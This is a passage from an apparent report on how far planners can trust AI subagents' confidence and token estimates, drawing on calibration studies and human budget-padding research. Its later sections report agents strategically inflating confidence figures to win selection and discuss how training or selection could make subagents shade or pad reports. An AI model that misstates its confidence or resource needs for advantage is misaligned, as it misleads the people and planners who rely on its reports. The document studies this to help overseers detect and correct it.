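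Kaddour and colleagues gave 100 random tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where a fix changes 107 lines in four files on average, to GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. All three models are now some way behind the best. A second agent running the same model, the judge, estimated the probability of success before, during and after the work. It could read the code but not run it. Before the work, the judge saw only the task and the existing code. During the work, it saw the record of the run so far, and afterwards it saw the finished code changes. Its estimates are close to self-reports but not quite the same, because the model was assessing another copy of itself.

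The table gives the average stated confidence, with the discrimination score in brackets (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). For the last column, the researchers told the judge to look for bugs before answering.

| Model | Actual success | Before | After | After a search for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% (0.62) | 73% (0.58) | 61% (0.55) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% (0.53) | 77% (0.51) | 62% (0.57) |
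| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% (0.64) | 61% (0.55) | 47% (0.64) |

Every average is far too high. The Brier scores range from 0.26 to 0.77, so all nine did worse than always answering 50%, which would score 0.25.

The discrimination scores are less certain because they come from only 100 tasks, with 22 to 35 successes. For Claude, the 95% interval was 0.49 to 0.78 before the work and 0.42 to 0.67 after it. Of the seven intervals Kaddour and colleagues report, only Claude's after a search for bugs (0.51 to 0.76) lies entirely above 0.5.

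For all three models, discrimination was slightly better in estimates made before the work than in those made after an ordinary review, even though the judge had less information beforehand. The differences are small enough to be due to chance. If they are real, it is probably because a plausible patch distracts the judge from what makes the task hard. In the dark-mode task, the judge's confidence rose from 45% to 82% after it saw a tidy patch, but the patch failed.

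The judges' confidence fell as the work went on, but it fell about as much in runs that succeeded as in runs that failed, so the drop is poor evidence that they were starting to recognise failure. Between the first quarter of the run and the third, average confidence fell from 67% to 47% for GPT, from 87% to 67% for Gemini and from 58% to 17% for Claude. Claude's fell slightly more in the successful runs, by 46 points against 38, so a planner that stopped runs after a sharp drop would probably have stopped runs that were going to succeed. Over the same stretch, Claude's discrimination fell from 0.62 to 0.52 and GPT's stayed near 0.53. Only Gemini's improved, from 0.49 to 0.64.

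Barkan and colleagues saw confidence move in the other direction when agents working on SWE-bench Verified estimated their chance of success after every tool call. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and GPT-4o was the only one of the ten models to become much less overconfident. The Sonnet models' discrimination between tasks they would solve and tasks they wouldn't improved at first, because their confidence rose quickly on the tasks they would solve. It later fell below its starting point as their confidence slowly rose on the others.

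These agents reported on their own work, while Kaddour and colleagues' judges read work they had not done. Perhaps an agent doing the work notices progress, while a judge reading it notices what is still missing. The models and tasks also differed, so this is only a guess. Either way, the trend in average confidence predicted failure poorly.

A newer model watching an older one can do better. In early-stopping tests on SWE-bench Verified, Liang and colleagues measured a discrimination of 0.75 for Claude Opus 5 watching Claude Sonnet 4.6, among runs that had cost about the same so far. GPT-5.6 models watching GPT-5.6 Luna scored only 0.60 to 0.63.

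### When the final answer is more informative

On some tasks, an agent's confidence at the end is a good guide to whether it succeeded. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gave five open-weight models research questions that required long web searches, and asked for a confidence figure at every step. Discrimination averaged no more than 0.60 halfway through, but rose to an average of 0.85 at the last step.

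The halfway figures are weak because agents often change direction, and did so at least once in 87% of runs on one set of questions. Low confidence halfway through may therefore refer to a line of search that the agent is about to drop. Confidence at the last step was 15 points higher than its average over the first 70% of the run when the answer was right, and 6 points lower when it was wrong. Li and colleagues therefore advise letting the run finish and using the final figure to decide whether to start again.

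Confidence at the end was probably so much more useful here than in Kaddour and colleagues' experiment because more evidence was available. An agent looking for a headmaster who became an ambassador can check a candidate against every clue in the question, but a judge reading a patch can't see the tests that the patch has to pass. *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) also provides evidence against a general advantage for early estimates. It reports that eight models acting as embodied agents (ones that act through a body, such as a robot's) all judged their work more accurately afterwards than beforehand, though still too generously.

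Current models have the same trouble with tests they can't see. In *OWE-Bench*, Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026) gave fourteen models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, 26 engineering tasks with limits of 4 to 18 hours. The models could try their solutions on some cases, but the final score came from hidden ones. Each model then read the log of each run it had made and forecast the hidden score. All fourteen forecast too high, by 21 points on average. Their 80% confidence ranges contained the true score in only 55% of runs.

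Solutions scored 18 points lower on the hidden cases than on the provided ones, while the agents had expected a drop of only 5.5. More checking did not help, because the agents' extra checks resembled the cases they already had. In half of the runs, the agent warned that its work might fail on new cases, but its forecasts were just as inflated in those runs. A planner that reads such a warning in a work report should not assume that the stated confidence already accounts for it.

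The forecasts contained some information about which attempts were better. Each model made eight attempts at each task. Always picking the best attempt would have improved on a random pick, and picking the attempt with the highest forecast gave 41% of that improvement. Picking by the score on the provided cases gave 50%, so a planner that has even an imperfect test should use it.

As with the failure monitors, recognising hard tasks and recognising bad attempts are different skills. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) measured them separately in a small Qwen model. After training, the agent recognised from its first step which tasks it would fail, but it had much more trouble telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. An agent like this could help a planner decide which subtasks to allocate compute to, but not which of three finished scripts to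 accept.

### Asking for bugs instead of approval

In their other prompt, Kaddour and colleagues told the judge to look for problems, such as unusual inputs the patch didn't handle, before estimating the chance of success. One task was to make a library catalogue return an extra identifier. The ordinary judge saw a small, sensible addition to a list of fields and gave the patch an 85% chance of success. The judge looking for bugs followed the data further and found that a later function would still leave the identifier out. It gave 25%, and the patch did fail.

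Average confidence fell by 12 to 15 points. A planner that accepts any patch with a stated confidence of at least 70% would accept 72% of the failed patches after ordinary reviews, but only 45% after searches for bugs. The search cost $0.52 per patch, compared with $0.23 for an ordinary review, which is cheap if a bad patch would do much damage.

A prompt like this improves discrimination only if it lowers confidence more in bad work than in good work. GPT's confidence fell about equally in both, by 11 points on successful patches and 12 on failed ones. Gemini's fell by 5 and 18 points, and Claude's by 8 and 16, which suggests that those two judges were finding real faults. With so few tasks, however, chance could explain both gaps.

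Asking several models for a verdict adds little protection if they share the same optimism. Before the work, the judges from all three models gave estimates on the same side of 50% for 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those unanimous verdicts were right. When the judges looked for bugs, they agreed on only 44% of tasks, but 38% of the unanimous verdicts were right. That accuracy is still poor, but the planner can use the disagreements to decide which tasks to check.

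### Correcting the level and keeping the order

If a judge is always too optimistic, a planner can correct its figures from past results without asking for anything new. Kaddour and colleagues did this for GPT's ordinary reviews with a standard method called Platt scaling. It converts a stated confidence s into

corrected probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(a × s + b))

where a and b are the two numbers that best fit the past outcomes. The researchers measured the result by expected calibration error. To calculate it, sort the forecasts into bands, find the gap between average forecast and actual success rate in each band, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more forecasts. The error was 0.42 for ordinary reviews and 0.30 after a search for bugs. Platt scaling cut it to 0.01. Kaddour and colleagues don't state whether they tested the formula on tasks other than those used to fit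 it, so 0.01 may be flattering.

Like the multiplier for token estimates, this correction can't improve discrimination. As long as a is positive, the tasks stay in the same order, so GPT's score would still be 0.58. A judge that answered 35% for every task would have had a calibration error of zero, but like subagent D, it would have been no help in choosing.

Correct levels do matter for some choices, though. Take a = 1 and b = −1.35, figures invented for illustration, which turn a stated 90% into 39% and a stated 50% into 30%. Suppose the planner can afford only one of two tasks:

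| Task | Tokens per attempt | Stated confidence | Tokens per success, as stated | Corrected probability | Tokens per success, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 200,000 | 90% | 222,000 | 39% | 514,000 |
| Y | 130,000 | 50% | 260,000 | 30% | 435,000 |

X looks cheaper per success at first, but Y does once the planner corrects the figures. The correction may also show that neither task is worth attempting, or that a more expensive model would be cheaper per success. But if the two tasks cost the same, the planner will choose X with or without the correction, and that choice will be right only as often as the original order was.

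The correction also has to match the situation. In the runs above, Claude's average confidence needed lowering from 58% to 27% at the first checkpoint and raising from 17% to 27% at the last. A formula fitted to hard tasks would make the planner too pessimistic about easy ones, and each model needs its own formula. On one narrow task, *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) found that for five of six models, stated confidence either didn't predict whether an answer was right or tended to be higher for wrong answers. Average confidence also differed greatly between models, so a planner that gave work to whichever subagent reported the highest figure would mostly be choosing the most overconfident model.

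A new version of a model also needs its own record. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 questions. It found that newer models were not always better calibrated, and that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated.

Barkan and colleagues gave models a chance to correct their estimates by offering each one nine programming contracts in a row. Each contract paid $1 for correct code and carried a $1 penalty for incorrect code. The model estimated its probability of success, accepted or declined the contract, and learned the result if it had accepted. The researchers chose the tasks so that each model could do half of them, which meant that accepting every contract would earn nothing on average.

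By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half of the offers, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed and roughly broke even. However, Sonnet 3.5 was no better than before at judging which tasks it could do. It had become more cautious, which a correction formula could also have achieved. Other models whose profits rose sharply got only slightly better at judging which tasks they could do.

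The contracts also give some evidence that the models' overconfidence is an error or a habit rather than a ploy. The models nearly always accepted a contract when their stated probability of success was above some threshold and declined when it was below. If they had privately expected to fail, they could have earned more by declining. The habit may come from reward-based training. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* cites work by Xie and colleagues (2026) in which models trained to imitate examples tended towards calibrated confidence, while training that optimised a reward made them overconfident.

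### Choosing with figures that are too high

Success estimates that are much too high can still save a planner a lot of tokens if the tasks with higher estimates are more likely to succeed. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 unsolved mathematics problems in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of solving. The researchers removed unsuitable entries, leaving 87. The model's average confidence was 61.7%, but it solved nine, or 10.3%.

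| Stated confidence | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 0 |

Discrimination was 0.71. Suppose each attempt had used 100,000 tokens. Attempting all 87 problems would have used 8.7 million tokens, or 967,000 per solution. The 17 problems with a stated confidence of at least 75% included four of the nine that the model solved, so attempting only those would have used 425,000 tokens per solution. A planner that relied on the average stated confidence would have expected to need only 162,000 tokens per solution. That estimate would have been far too low, but the planner would still have been right to start with the problems that had the highest stated confidence. The size of the saving is uncertain because the model solved only nine problems, some of them with similar proofs.

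Part of the inflation probably comes from how the model made the list. It kept the problems that looked most solvable, which favours problems whose chances it had overestimated. The same thing happens when a planner collects many estimates and gives resources to the tasks with the highest ones. Even if the estimates are right on average, those for the chosen tasks will tend to be too high, so the planner should fit its correction to tasks it selected in the same way.

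To improve the order itself, the planner needs new information about the tasks. Searching for bugs or testing on cases the subagent hasn't seen can supply some. The model's internal states are another possible source, if the planner can read them. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) tested three small open models on coding tasks. It found that detectors reading these states separated successes from failures better than the probabilities of the model's output tokens did, in all nine combinations of model and task type.

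## How people pad budgets and what reduces it

The agents had little to gain from getting most of the estimates described so far wrong, because nothing depended on them. People who draw up budgets often benefit from a wrong figure, and economists and accountants have studied for decades how they respond. Padding a budget means asking for more than one expects to need, and accountants call the excess "budgetary slack".

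### Why an official might want a bigger budget

In *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971), the economist William Niskanen modelled a government agency whose head wants the largest possible budget, because a large budget tends to bring pay, staff and status. The agency is the only supplier of a service. The legislature that funds it knows how much it values the service but not what the service costs. The agency offers a fixed amount of service for a fixed sum, and the legislature can only accept or reject the offer.

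Suppose the legislature values Q thousand safety inspections a year at 12Q − Q² million dollars, and each thousand costs the agency $8 million. The net benefit is largest at Q = 2, when the inspections are worth $20 million and cost $16 million. An agency that wants the largest budget offers four thousand inspections for $32 million. The legislature has no reason to refuse, because the inspections are worth what they cost, but the agency is twice the right size and the public gets no net benefit.

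The agency in this example is too big, but its budget isn't padded, because each inspection still costs only what it has to. Jean-Luc Migué and Gérard Bélanger argued in 1974 that officials prefer spare money to a large operation. An agency run by such officials would offer two thousand inspections for $20 million and have $4 million left for easier hours or favourite projects. Niskanen later accepted that this better described what officials want.

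Other critics thought he had made the legislature too passive. Gary Miller and Terry Moe (1983) pointed out that a legislature can hide how much it values a service and make the agency state its costs first, which removes much of the agency's advantage. Patrick Dunleavy argued that senior officials benefit little from most of their agencies' budgets and care more about interesting work. The studies that André Blais and Stéphane Dion collected in *The Budget-Maximizing Bureaucrat* (1991) suggest that officials do usually ask for more, but that budget growth is at most weakly linked to their pay and careers.

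A planner is in the same position as the legislature when a subagent proposes both the scope of a job and its token budget. In the billing example, C's request for 350,000 tokens might cover a search of more code than is worth searching, or it might include 150,000 spare tokens. A token count would reveal the spare tokens if C left them unused, but it wouldn't show that the search was too large.

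### Slack in company budgets

Schiff and Lewin (1970, reprinted 2019), in *The impact of people on budgets*, argued that company managers can best reach their personal goals with a slack budget and will therefore influence the budget to get one. In an earlier article on company divisions, they put slack at as much as 20% to 25% of budgeted operating expenses. Mohamed Onsi found support for their argument in 1973, when 80% of the middle managers in his sample told him they bargained for slack.

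Schatzberg and Stevens (2008), in *Public and Private Forms of Opportunism within the Organization*, note that top managers in Onsi's study had at least a rough idea of how much slack the budgets contained, and that Kenneth Merchant (1989) found corporations allowing slack as a reward for good performance. Some slack is also useful as a reserve against surprises. Slack harms a company most when the company doesn't know about it, because it then turns down other work it could afford.

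For *Budgetary Slack in Ireland*, Prendergast (1999) surveyed managers at four organisations in the country and received 74 usable replies. Agreement with statements implying that colleagues padded their budgets was 84%, though managers admitted to less padding in their own units. Prendergast expected more slack where managers had more say over their budgets, where the organisation put more weight on budgets, and where units depended more on one another. None of these was a statistically significant predictor of slack in the combined data.

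His 25 interviews were more informative. In the company with the least slack, managers said that the finance department understood their costs too well for padding to work. One of its accounting managers thought a unit could pad only for something new that finance didn't understand. In another company, managers could not propose a cost above what an outside supplier would charge, and one of them said that "you look a Wally" if you come in 20% under budget. The sample is small and self-reported, and Prendergast concluded that one of the four companies had much more slack than its questionnaires showed. Still, the interviews suggest that a reviewer who knows what the work should cost protects better against padding than one who only insists on the budget.

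A reviewer who lacks that knowledge may cut every request by the same percentage. An article from Columbia Business School warns that repeated cuts like this encourage divisions to pad their budgets. The article offers no data, but a strategic subagent would also pad its requests if it could predict the cuts.

### Money left at the end of the year

Padding also depends on what happens to unused resources. Many US government agencies lose any money they haven't committed by the end of the financial year. In *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?*, Liebman and Mahoney (2017) found that federal agencies spent 4.9 times as much on contracts in the last week of the year as in an average earlier week.

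A year-end rush isn't necessarily wasteful, because an agency that can't predict its needs is sensible to hold a reserve and may find good uses for it late in the year. To test for waste, Liebman and Mahoney compared the quality ratings of information technology projects and found that those begun at the end of the year had substantially lower ratings. In an earlier version of the paper, they also looked at an agency with special permission to carry unused technology money into the next year. That agency's year-end rush was small, as you would expect if expiry causes the problem, though it was only one agency.

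Even an agency that isn't greedy will behave like this if it values a mediocre project slightly more than nothing, because the money will be worth nothing to it next week. A subagent told to be thorough, with 100,000 tokens left, would be in much the same position. One more pass through the code might find something, and the subagent would lose nothing by using the tokens.

Officials may also fear that unspent money will lead to a smaller budget next year. Joseph Berliner described the same problem with production targets in *Factory and Manager in the USSR* (1957), which drew on interviews with former Soviet managers. A factory that beat its target could expect a higher one the next year, so its managers held back output and hid how much the factory could produce. Economists call this the ratchet effect, because the target moves in only one direction.

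A ratchet has also reduced padding in the laboratory. Chow, Cooper and Haddad (1991) set a lower limit on each participant's production budget based on past performance, and this reduced padding as much as a pay scheme designed to reward honest budgets. The limit stopped people from proposing an easy target after a good result. Over a longer period, though, it gives them a reason to avoid good results, and they have little time to learn this in an experiment of a few rounds.

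### Asking for too little

People can also profit from estimates that are too low. *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Bent Flyvbjerg, Mette Skamris Holm and Søren Buhl, 2002) compared estimated and actual costs for 258 transport projects in 20 countries. Actual costs exceeded the estimate in 86% of the projects and were 28% higher on average across all of them. The average overrun was 45% for railways, 34% for bridges and tunnels, and 20% for roads.

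They concluded that the best explanation for the cost overruns was deliberate misrepresentation to get projects approved. Honest errors should include overestimates as well as underestimates, and should shrink as forecasters learn from them, but the overruns were as large as they had been 70 years before. Promoters also risk little by understating a project's cost, since few governments will abandon a half-built bridge.

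However, the pattern is weaker evidence of lying than it looks. Suppose ten possible railways would each cost $100 million, and honest engineers estimate them at $80 million to $120 million. A government that builds the five with the lowest estimates will have an overrun on almost every one, although nobody lied. Jonas Eliasson and Mogens Fosgerau made this argument in 2013. Choosing projects with low estimates can't easily explain why governments kept using estimates they could have corrected from experience, but it does mean the size of the average overrun doesn't measure dishonesty.

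People overstate or understate a cost depending on what they are trying to get. A division sure of its funding gains from a high estimate, but a project competing for approval has reason to estimate low. A planner that gives a subtask to whichever subagent requests the fewest tokens, and then grants extra tokens for any overrun, risks getting estimates that are too low.

### Measuring padding in the laboratory

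Researchers studying real organizations seldom know what a manager actually expected when proposing a budget. Experimenters can measure that expectation or set it themselves. In a typical experiment, students play subordinates who do a simple task and propose the production budget a superior will judge them against. Padding then means proposing a target below what they expect to produce, which is like a subagent asking for more tokens than it expects to need.

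*The Effects of Reputation and Ethics on Budgetary Slack* (Stevens, 2002) summarises the early results. Mark Young (1985) found that risk aversion was an important cause of padding, as one would expect if an easy target works as insurance. Telling the superior what the subordinate could produce did not significantly reduce padding, but it made subordinates feel more social pressure to be truthful, and those who felt more pressure padded less.

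In *Participative Budgeting*, Chow, Cooper and Waller (1988) also varied how subordinates were paid. Under their slack-inducing scheme, a low budget paid best. Their truth-inducing scheme rewarded a higher budget but penalised falling short of it, with the reward and penalty set so that subordinates did best by proposing what they expected to produce. Slack was significantly lower under the truth-inducing scheme when the superior didn't know what the subordinate could do, but did not differ significantly between the schemes when the superior did know.

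This suggests that elaborate incentives are worth the trouble for a planner only where it can't get the information another way. Even there, they may not work on everyone. William Waller (1988) found that switching to the truth-inducing scheme significantly reduced slack only among people who were indifferent to risk. A cautious person may still propose a low budget under such a scheme, accepting slightly lower average pay in exchange for steadier pay.

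### Reputation and conscience

People in these experiments padded their budgets much less than they had a financial incentive to. Waller's participants set their budgets at 80% of the output they expected, although a budget of zero would have maximised their pay. They may have thought padding was wrong, wanted to look honest, or failed to understand the pay scheme. In some of the experiments, other people had counted each participant's output, so anyone who padded could expect someone to notice.

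Stevens tried to separate these explanations. He had 52 accounting students decode numbers into letters for five rounds of three minutes each. Each student received $1.35 a round plus five cents for every unit above their own budget. Someone who could produce 15 units would earn no bonus with a budget of 15 and 75 cents with a budget of zero. The students read in the instructions that the company would like budgets to match forecasts, but they were free to choose their budgets.

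Stevens also varied what the manager, played by the experimenter, could see. The table gives the average slack in the last round. It also gives the students' later ratings, from 1 to 7, of how much they cared about the manager's opinion of their budgets and how unethical they thought a low budget would be.

| What the manager saw | Slack, as a share of expected output | Concern for reputation | Ethical concern |
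|---|---|---|---|
| Budget and previous output | 36% | 4.47 | 4.94 |
| Budget only | 26% | 3.88 | 4.94 |
| Neither | 60% | 2.83 | 4.56 |

Only the difference between 26% and 60% was statistically significant, so there is no sign that each extra piece of information reduced slack further. Concern for reputation fell as the manager saw less, while ethical concern hardly changed. Students who reported more of either concern padded less, with a correlation of about −0.5 for each. But they rated their concerns after setting their budgets, so some may have adjusted their opinions to fit what they had done.

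Students also varied widely around these averages. In every group and every round, some took as much slack as they could and others took as little as possible. Among those whose manager saw nothing, more students took the maximum as the rounds went on. There were only five rounds, and an average student could gain at most about 75 cents per round by padding, so these figures probably don't show how people would behave after years in a job with more at stake.

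Another group in the same experiment worked under truth-inducing pay. *Determinants of Moral Judgments Regarding Budgetary Slack* (Hobson, Mellon and Stevens, 2011) reports that this group's slack in the last round was 3.6% of expected output, compared with 41.1% for all the students in the table combined. Changing the pay removed nearly all the padding and had a larger effect than any change in what the manager saw.

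The students with slack-inducing pay padded far more, and they were also the group that, on average, judged significant padding to be unethical. A group's disapproval of padding is therefore poor evidence that its members don't do it. Hobson and colleagues think the conflict between money and honesty made these students see the budget as a moral question.

### Partial honesty and shared gains

A simpler experiment removes the production task. In *Honesty in Managerial Reporting* (2001), Evans, Hannan, Krishnan and Moser had participants ask a company's headquarters for money to cover a cost that only they knew. Headquarters approved the request and never learned the true cost, and the participant kept the difference. Evans and colleagues scored each request by how much of the possible slack the participant gave up:

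honesty = 1 − (requested cost − actual cost) / (highest allowed cost − actual cost)

If the actual cost is 5,000, the limit is 6,000 and the manager asks for 5,400, the honesty score is 1 − 400/1,000 = 0.6. Many participants asked for more than the actual cost but less than the limit, and they did not lie more when lying paid more. Standard economic theory predicts that everyone would ask for the limit, which gives a score of zero.

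People pad budgets more when colleagues also benefit. Church, Hannan and Kuang (2012), in *Shared interest and honesty in budget reporting*, paired 87 student managers with assistants who had no say in the budget request. Costs ranged from 4,000 to 6,000 units of play money. In one version the manager kept all the padding, and in the other the assistant got half. The researchers adjusted the exchange rate so that the manager gained the same amount from each unit of padding in both versions.

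Average slack rose from 975 to 1,093 units when the assistant shared it, and honesty fell from 0.19 to 0.10. It made no difference whether the assistant could see the true cost. The statistical evidence for the effect of sharing is fairly weak (p = 0.04 on a one-sided test). In a follow-up, managers who could choose to keep either 50% or 80% of the slack chose 80% in 78% of cases and padded just as much. Church and colleagues think managers used helping a colleague mainly as an excuse. In a second experiment, managers who knew that their assistant preferred a truthful report padded less.

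Even the more honest of these groups took about four-fifths of the available slack, while Waller's participants took a fifth. The experiments differ in too many ways to tell what caused the gap, and none of these percentages is a good measure of how much people normally pad.

### When the superior can refuse

In most of these experiments, superiors had to accept whatever budget the subordinate proposed. Schatzberg and Stevens gave some superiors the power to reject it. Their 96 MBA students took turns as managers and as producers, who proposed a budget openly and then secretly chose high or low effort. The power to reject cut slack by about half.

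Managers did not use that power to remove all the slack. Those who allowed more slack expected more effort in return and on average got it, especially when the same manager and producer worked together for many rounds. This exchange raised the managers' expected pay without reducing the producers'. A company that can see slack but not effort may therefore do better if it tolerates some slack.

The possibility of rejection may also change how people think about the request. Rankin, Schwartz and Young (2008) compared budgets that stated a project's cost with budgets that offered the superior a share of the profit. The sums were the same, but only a stated cost could be a lie. Requiring subordinates to state the cost reduced slack when they had the final word. It made no difference when the superior could refuse, apparently because subordinates then saw the budget as a negotiation.

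In *The Robustness of Honesty Effects on Budget Proposals*, Douthit and Stevens (2015) suspected that this result came from letting subordinates see how much the superior earned, which drew their attention to fairness. In their experiment, each project brought in 200 units and cost between 0 and 200. The subordinate learned the cost and made a proposal. If the superior rejected it, neither earned anything from the project.

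| Did the subordinate know the superior's pay? | Form of the proposal | Share of possible slack taken | Proposals rejected | Superior's average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Offer of profit | 56% | 34% | 35 |
| Yes | Statement of cost | 49% | 22% | 45 |
| No | Offer of profit | 61% | 32% | 30 |
| No | Statement of cost | 41% | 29% | 49 |

When subordinates did not know the superior's pay, as is usual in a company, a statement of cost cut slack by about a third. When they did know it, the effect was small and might be due to chance. Superiors turned down between 22% and 34% of the proposals even though no project could lose money, and each time both people lost what the project would have earned.

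These results support asking a subagent how many tokens it expects to use instead of how many it wants. This only requires rewording the question, and the planner can later compare the answer with the number of tokens used. The change is therefore worth making even if people's reluctance to state a falsehood turns out not to carry over to language models.

A planner could also remind subagents to be honest. A thesis, *Can honesty reminders reduce budgetary slack?*, found that reminders reduced padding and worked marginally better than penalties, with a larger advantage when padding paid more. It builds on a theory by Mazar, Amir and Ariely (2008) that people cheat only as much as they can while still thinking of themselves as honest. One of the best-known experiments behind that theory found that people cheated less after trying to recall the Ten Commandments. When Verschuere and colleagues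 (2018) repeated it in many laboratories, the reminder did not reduce cheating, so a planner shouldn't rely on reminders where a false figure would do serious harm.

### Does a subagent have the same reasons to pad?

People are most likely to pad their budgets when they alone know what a job needs, when they gain from whatever is left over, when reviewers can't judge the request, and when spending less now means a smaller budget later. Each of these conditions only partly applies to subagents.

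Participants in the cost-reporting experiments knew the true cost exactly. A subagent also has private information, particularly at the start, but its own forecast may be wrong by a factor of two, so it can add 20% to an honest guess and still ask for too little. Current agents mostly underestimate the tokens they need, so a planner that assumes padding and trims every request would usually make a shortage worse. However, the agents had nothing to gain from higher estimates in the tests that found this, so the results don't show what they would do if asking for more benefited them.

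The comparison between people and subagents is weakest on what they gain from unused resources. Students took their winnings home, and an official with a generous budget has an easier year. A subagent that finishes with 150,000 tokens unspent can't keep them, and its run ends. But a larger grant can give it a better chance of finishing its job, which makes it more like Young's risk-averse students than like Migué and Bélanger's officials.

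Subagents that can start subagents of their own are an exception. They can use extra tokens to run more helpers and parallel attempts, so almost any grant is useful to them. If their training rewarded results regardless of the compute used, they could easily end up like Niskanen's agency, doing more work than the job is worth.

A planner can review spending better than most finance departments, because the provider counts every token. But Stevens's manager also had figures for past output in one condition, and slack still averaged 36%. The manager had no power to act on it. The Irish finance department deterred padding because it knew what the work should cost and could object. A planner can learn what work should take from its records of past jobs. It can also give a sample of subtasks to two subagents independently and compare their token counts, a check few companies can afford.

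A planner that follows the earlier advice about ratios will adjust future grants based on past use, which creates a ratchet. The ratchet gives a subagent a reason to waste tokens only if later grants matter to it. A fresh copy that remembers no previous jobs has no such reason, unless its instructions include its record or its developers trained it on sequences of jobs in which using fewer tokens led to tighter budgets.

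Concern for reputation also requires some memory, or at least a reason to care about the reader's opinion. Developers train models to be honest, which might have the same effect as the students' ethical concern. But while a company with many managers will have some who are scrupulous and some who are greedy, a planner that uses many copies of one model is likely to get the same habit from all of them.

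### When to expect padding anyway

A planner's rules can give a subagent a motive to pad its estimates. Suppose the planner ignores leftover tokens but counts a job as failed if the subagent exceeds its grant. Subagent A first estimated that the conversion script would take 200,000 tokens, and the record of its 19 past jobs shows how often various grants would have been enough.

| Tokens granted | Chance of finishing within the grant |
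|---|---|
| 200,000 | about 25% |
| 280,000 | 50% |
| 460,000 | 80% |
| 600,000 | 90% |
| 900,000 | 95% |

Under this rule, A has no reason to stop at any of these figures. A human manager would ask for as much as he thought he could get, and a subagent trained under the same rule would probably learn to do so too. If unused tokens also counted against A, each further increase would have a downside, and at some point asking for more would no longer be worthwhile.

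The 900,000 figure is padding if the planner asked how many tokens A expected to use, but an honest answer if the planner asked for a grant that would be enough 95% of the time. To tell the two apart, a planner should ask for both figures and decide for itself how much of the reserve to hold.

Padding may also come from the company that supplies a subagent. If the company charges by the token, it earns more when the subagent uses more tokens, whether or not the model has any preference. It can write the subagent's instructions and set how much checking the subagent does by default, and customers often can't tell which checks the job needed. In that case, the planner is dealing with an ordinary supplier, and the evidence on human budgets applies directly.

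## Whether AI agents shade their reports when something depends on them

A rule that rewards padding will change a subagent's report only if something leads the subagent to respond to the reward. People already want money and easier work when they start a job, but a subagent's reasons have to come from its instructions, its training or the people who run it.

### Where a stake could come from

The simplest source of a subagent's stake in its report is the prompt. If the planner writes that only the two most confident subagents may continue, a model trained to follow instructions may try to be one of them, even if being chosen serves no other goal it has. The planner can remove this stake by deleting that sentence.

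Training can give a model a stake in what it reports that is much harder to remove. Developers often run a model on many tasks, score the results and adjust the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. If confident reports earned higher scores, the model may keep giving them even when nothing depends on the answer. It may also have learned something more flexible, such as working out what the reader rewards, in which case its reports will change with the stakes.

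Selection can produce exaggeration without any training. Suppose a company runs ten versions of a subagent that each succeed half the time. Five usually state a confidence of 60%, and the other five 80%. The planner gives each job to a subagent that states the highest confidence, and every month the company drops the versions that got no work. After a month only the 80% versions are left, although no version has changed and nobody wanted exaggeration.

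The stake may also belong to an outside owner instead of the model, as with the supplier that charges by the token.

A useful way to distinguish strategic errors from habitual ones is to ask the same agent for the same figure with and without a reward that depends on the answer, since only strategic errors change with the stakes.

### The same question with and without a payoff

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made this comparison with 200 web-search queries in *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*. Six agents proposed material for each query, and a coordinator had room for two of them. Two agents ran on Qwen3-8B and two on Qwen3-4B, both small models, and the other two ran on the much larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

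Each agent first found its material and stated how likely it was to be relevant. The researchers froze the material, the evidence and this first figure so that new information could not affect later answers. They then asked the same model for a final figure under three conditions. In the neutral condition, they asked again. In the selection condition, they announced a benefit for agents chosen by the coordinator, which chose those with the highest figures. The last condition added a payment for accuracy based on the Brier score. The agents had no tool for calculating which figure would earn them the most.

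| Condition | Average change from neutral (95% interval) | Average distance from frozen figure | Eligible agents crossing the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0 | 0.185 | 0% |
| Selection | +0.218 (0.196 to 0.249) | 0.387 | 95.8% |
| Selection and Brier score | +0.070 (0.053 to 0.088) | 0.225 | 51.6% |

The eligible agents were those whose frozen figure was too low to win a place, which should be about four of the six on each query. When agents were rewarded for being selected, nearly all of the eligible ones gave a figure above the cutoff. Only two agents could win a place on each query, so the cutoff was presumably the one set by the original figures. If every subagent does this, the planner gets six high numbers and loses much of the information it needs to choose between them.

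Answers moved by 0.185 on average even in the neutral condition, so a planner shouldn't conclude that a single subagent is shading just because its second figure differs from its first. The rise of 0.218 is stronger evidence because it is an average over 1,200 reports, compared with a control that had the same kind of variation.

The Brier payment had only a partial effect, which is unsurprising given the sums. A place was worth 1 unit, and overstating one's belief by d lowered the expected accuracy payment by d². An agent that believed 0.4 and needed 0.7 to be chosen would lose 0.09 and gain 1. The odd thing is that almost half of the eligible agents stayed below the cutoff. In another test, where agents saw their competitors' figures and could consult a list of what each possible answer would pay, 75.3% crossed. Some of the restraint in the unaided test may have come from not doing the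 arithmetic. (A payment rule that cancelled the benefit of being chosen nearly ended the crossing.)

The agents raised their confidence figures because high figures won. *The Confidence Game* (2026), a theoretical study of users deciding whether to delegate, finds that an agent can gain by understating its confidence only when the user reads a low figure as at least as good a sign as a high one. In its model, that can't happen if more than half of the agents are honest.

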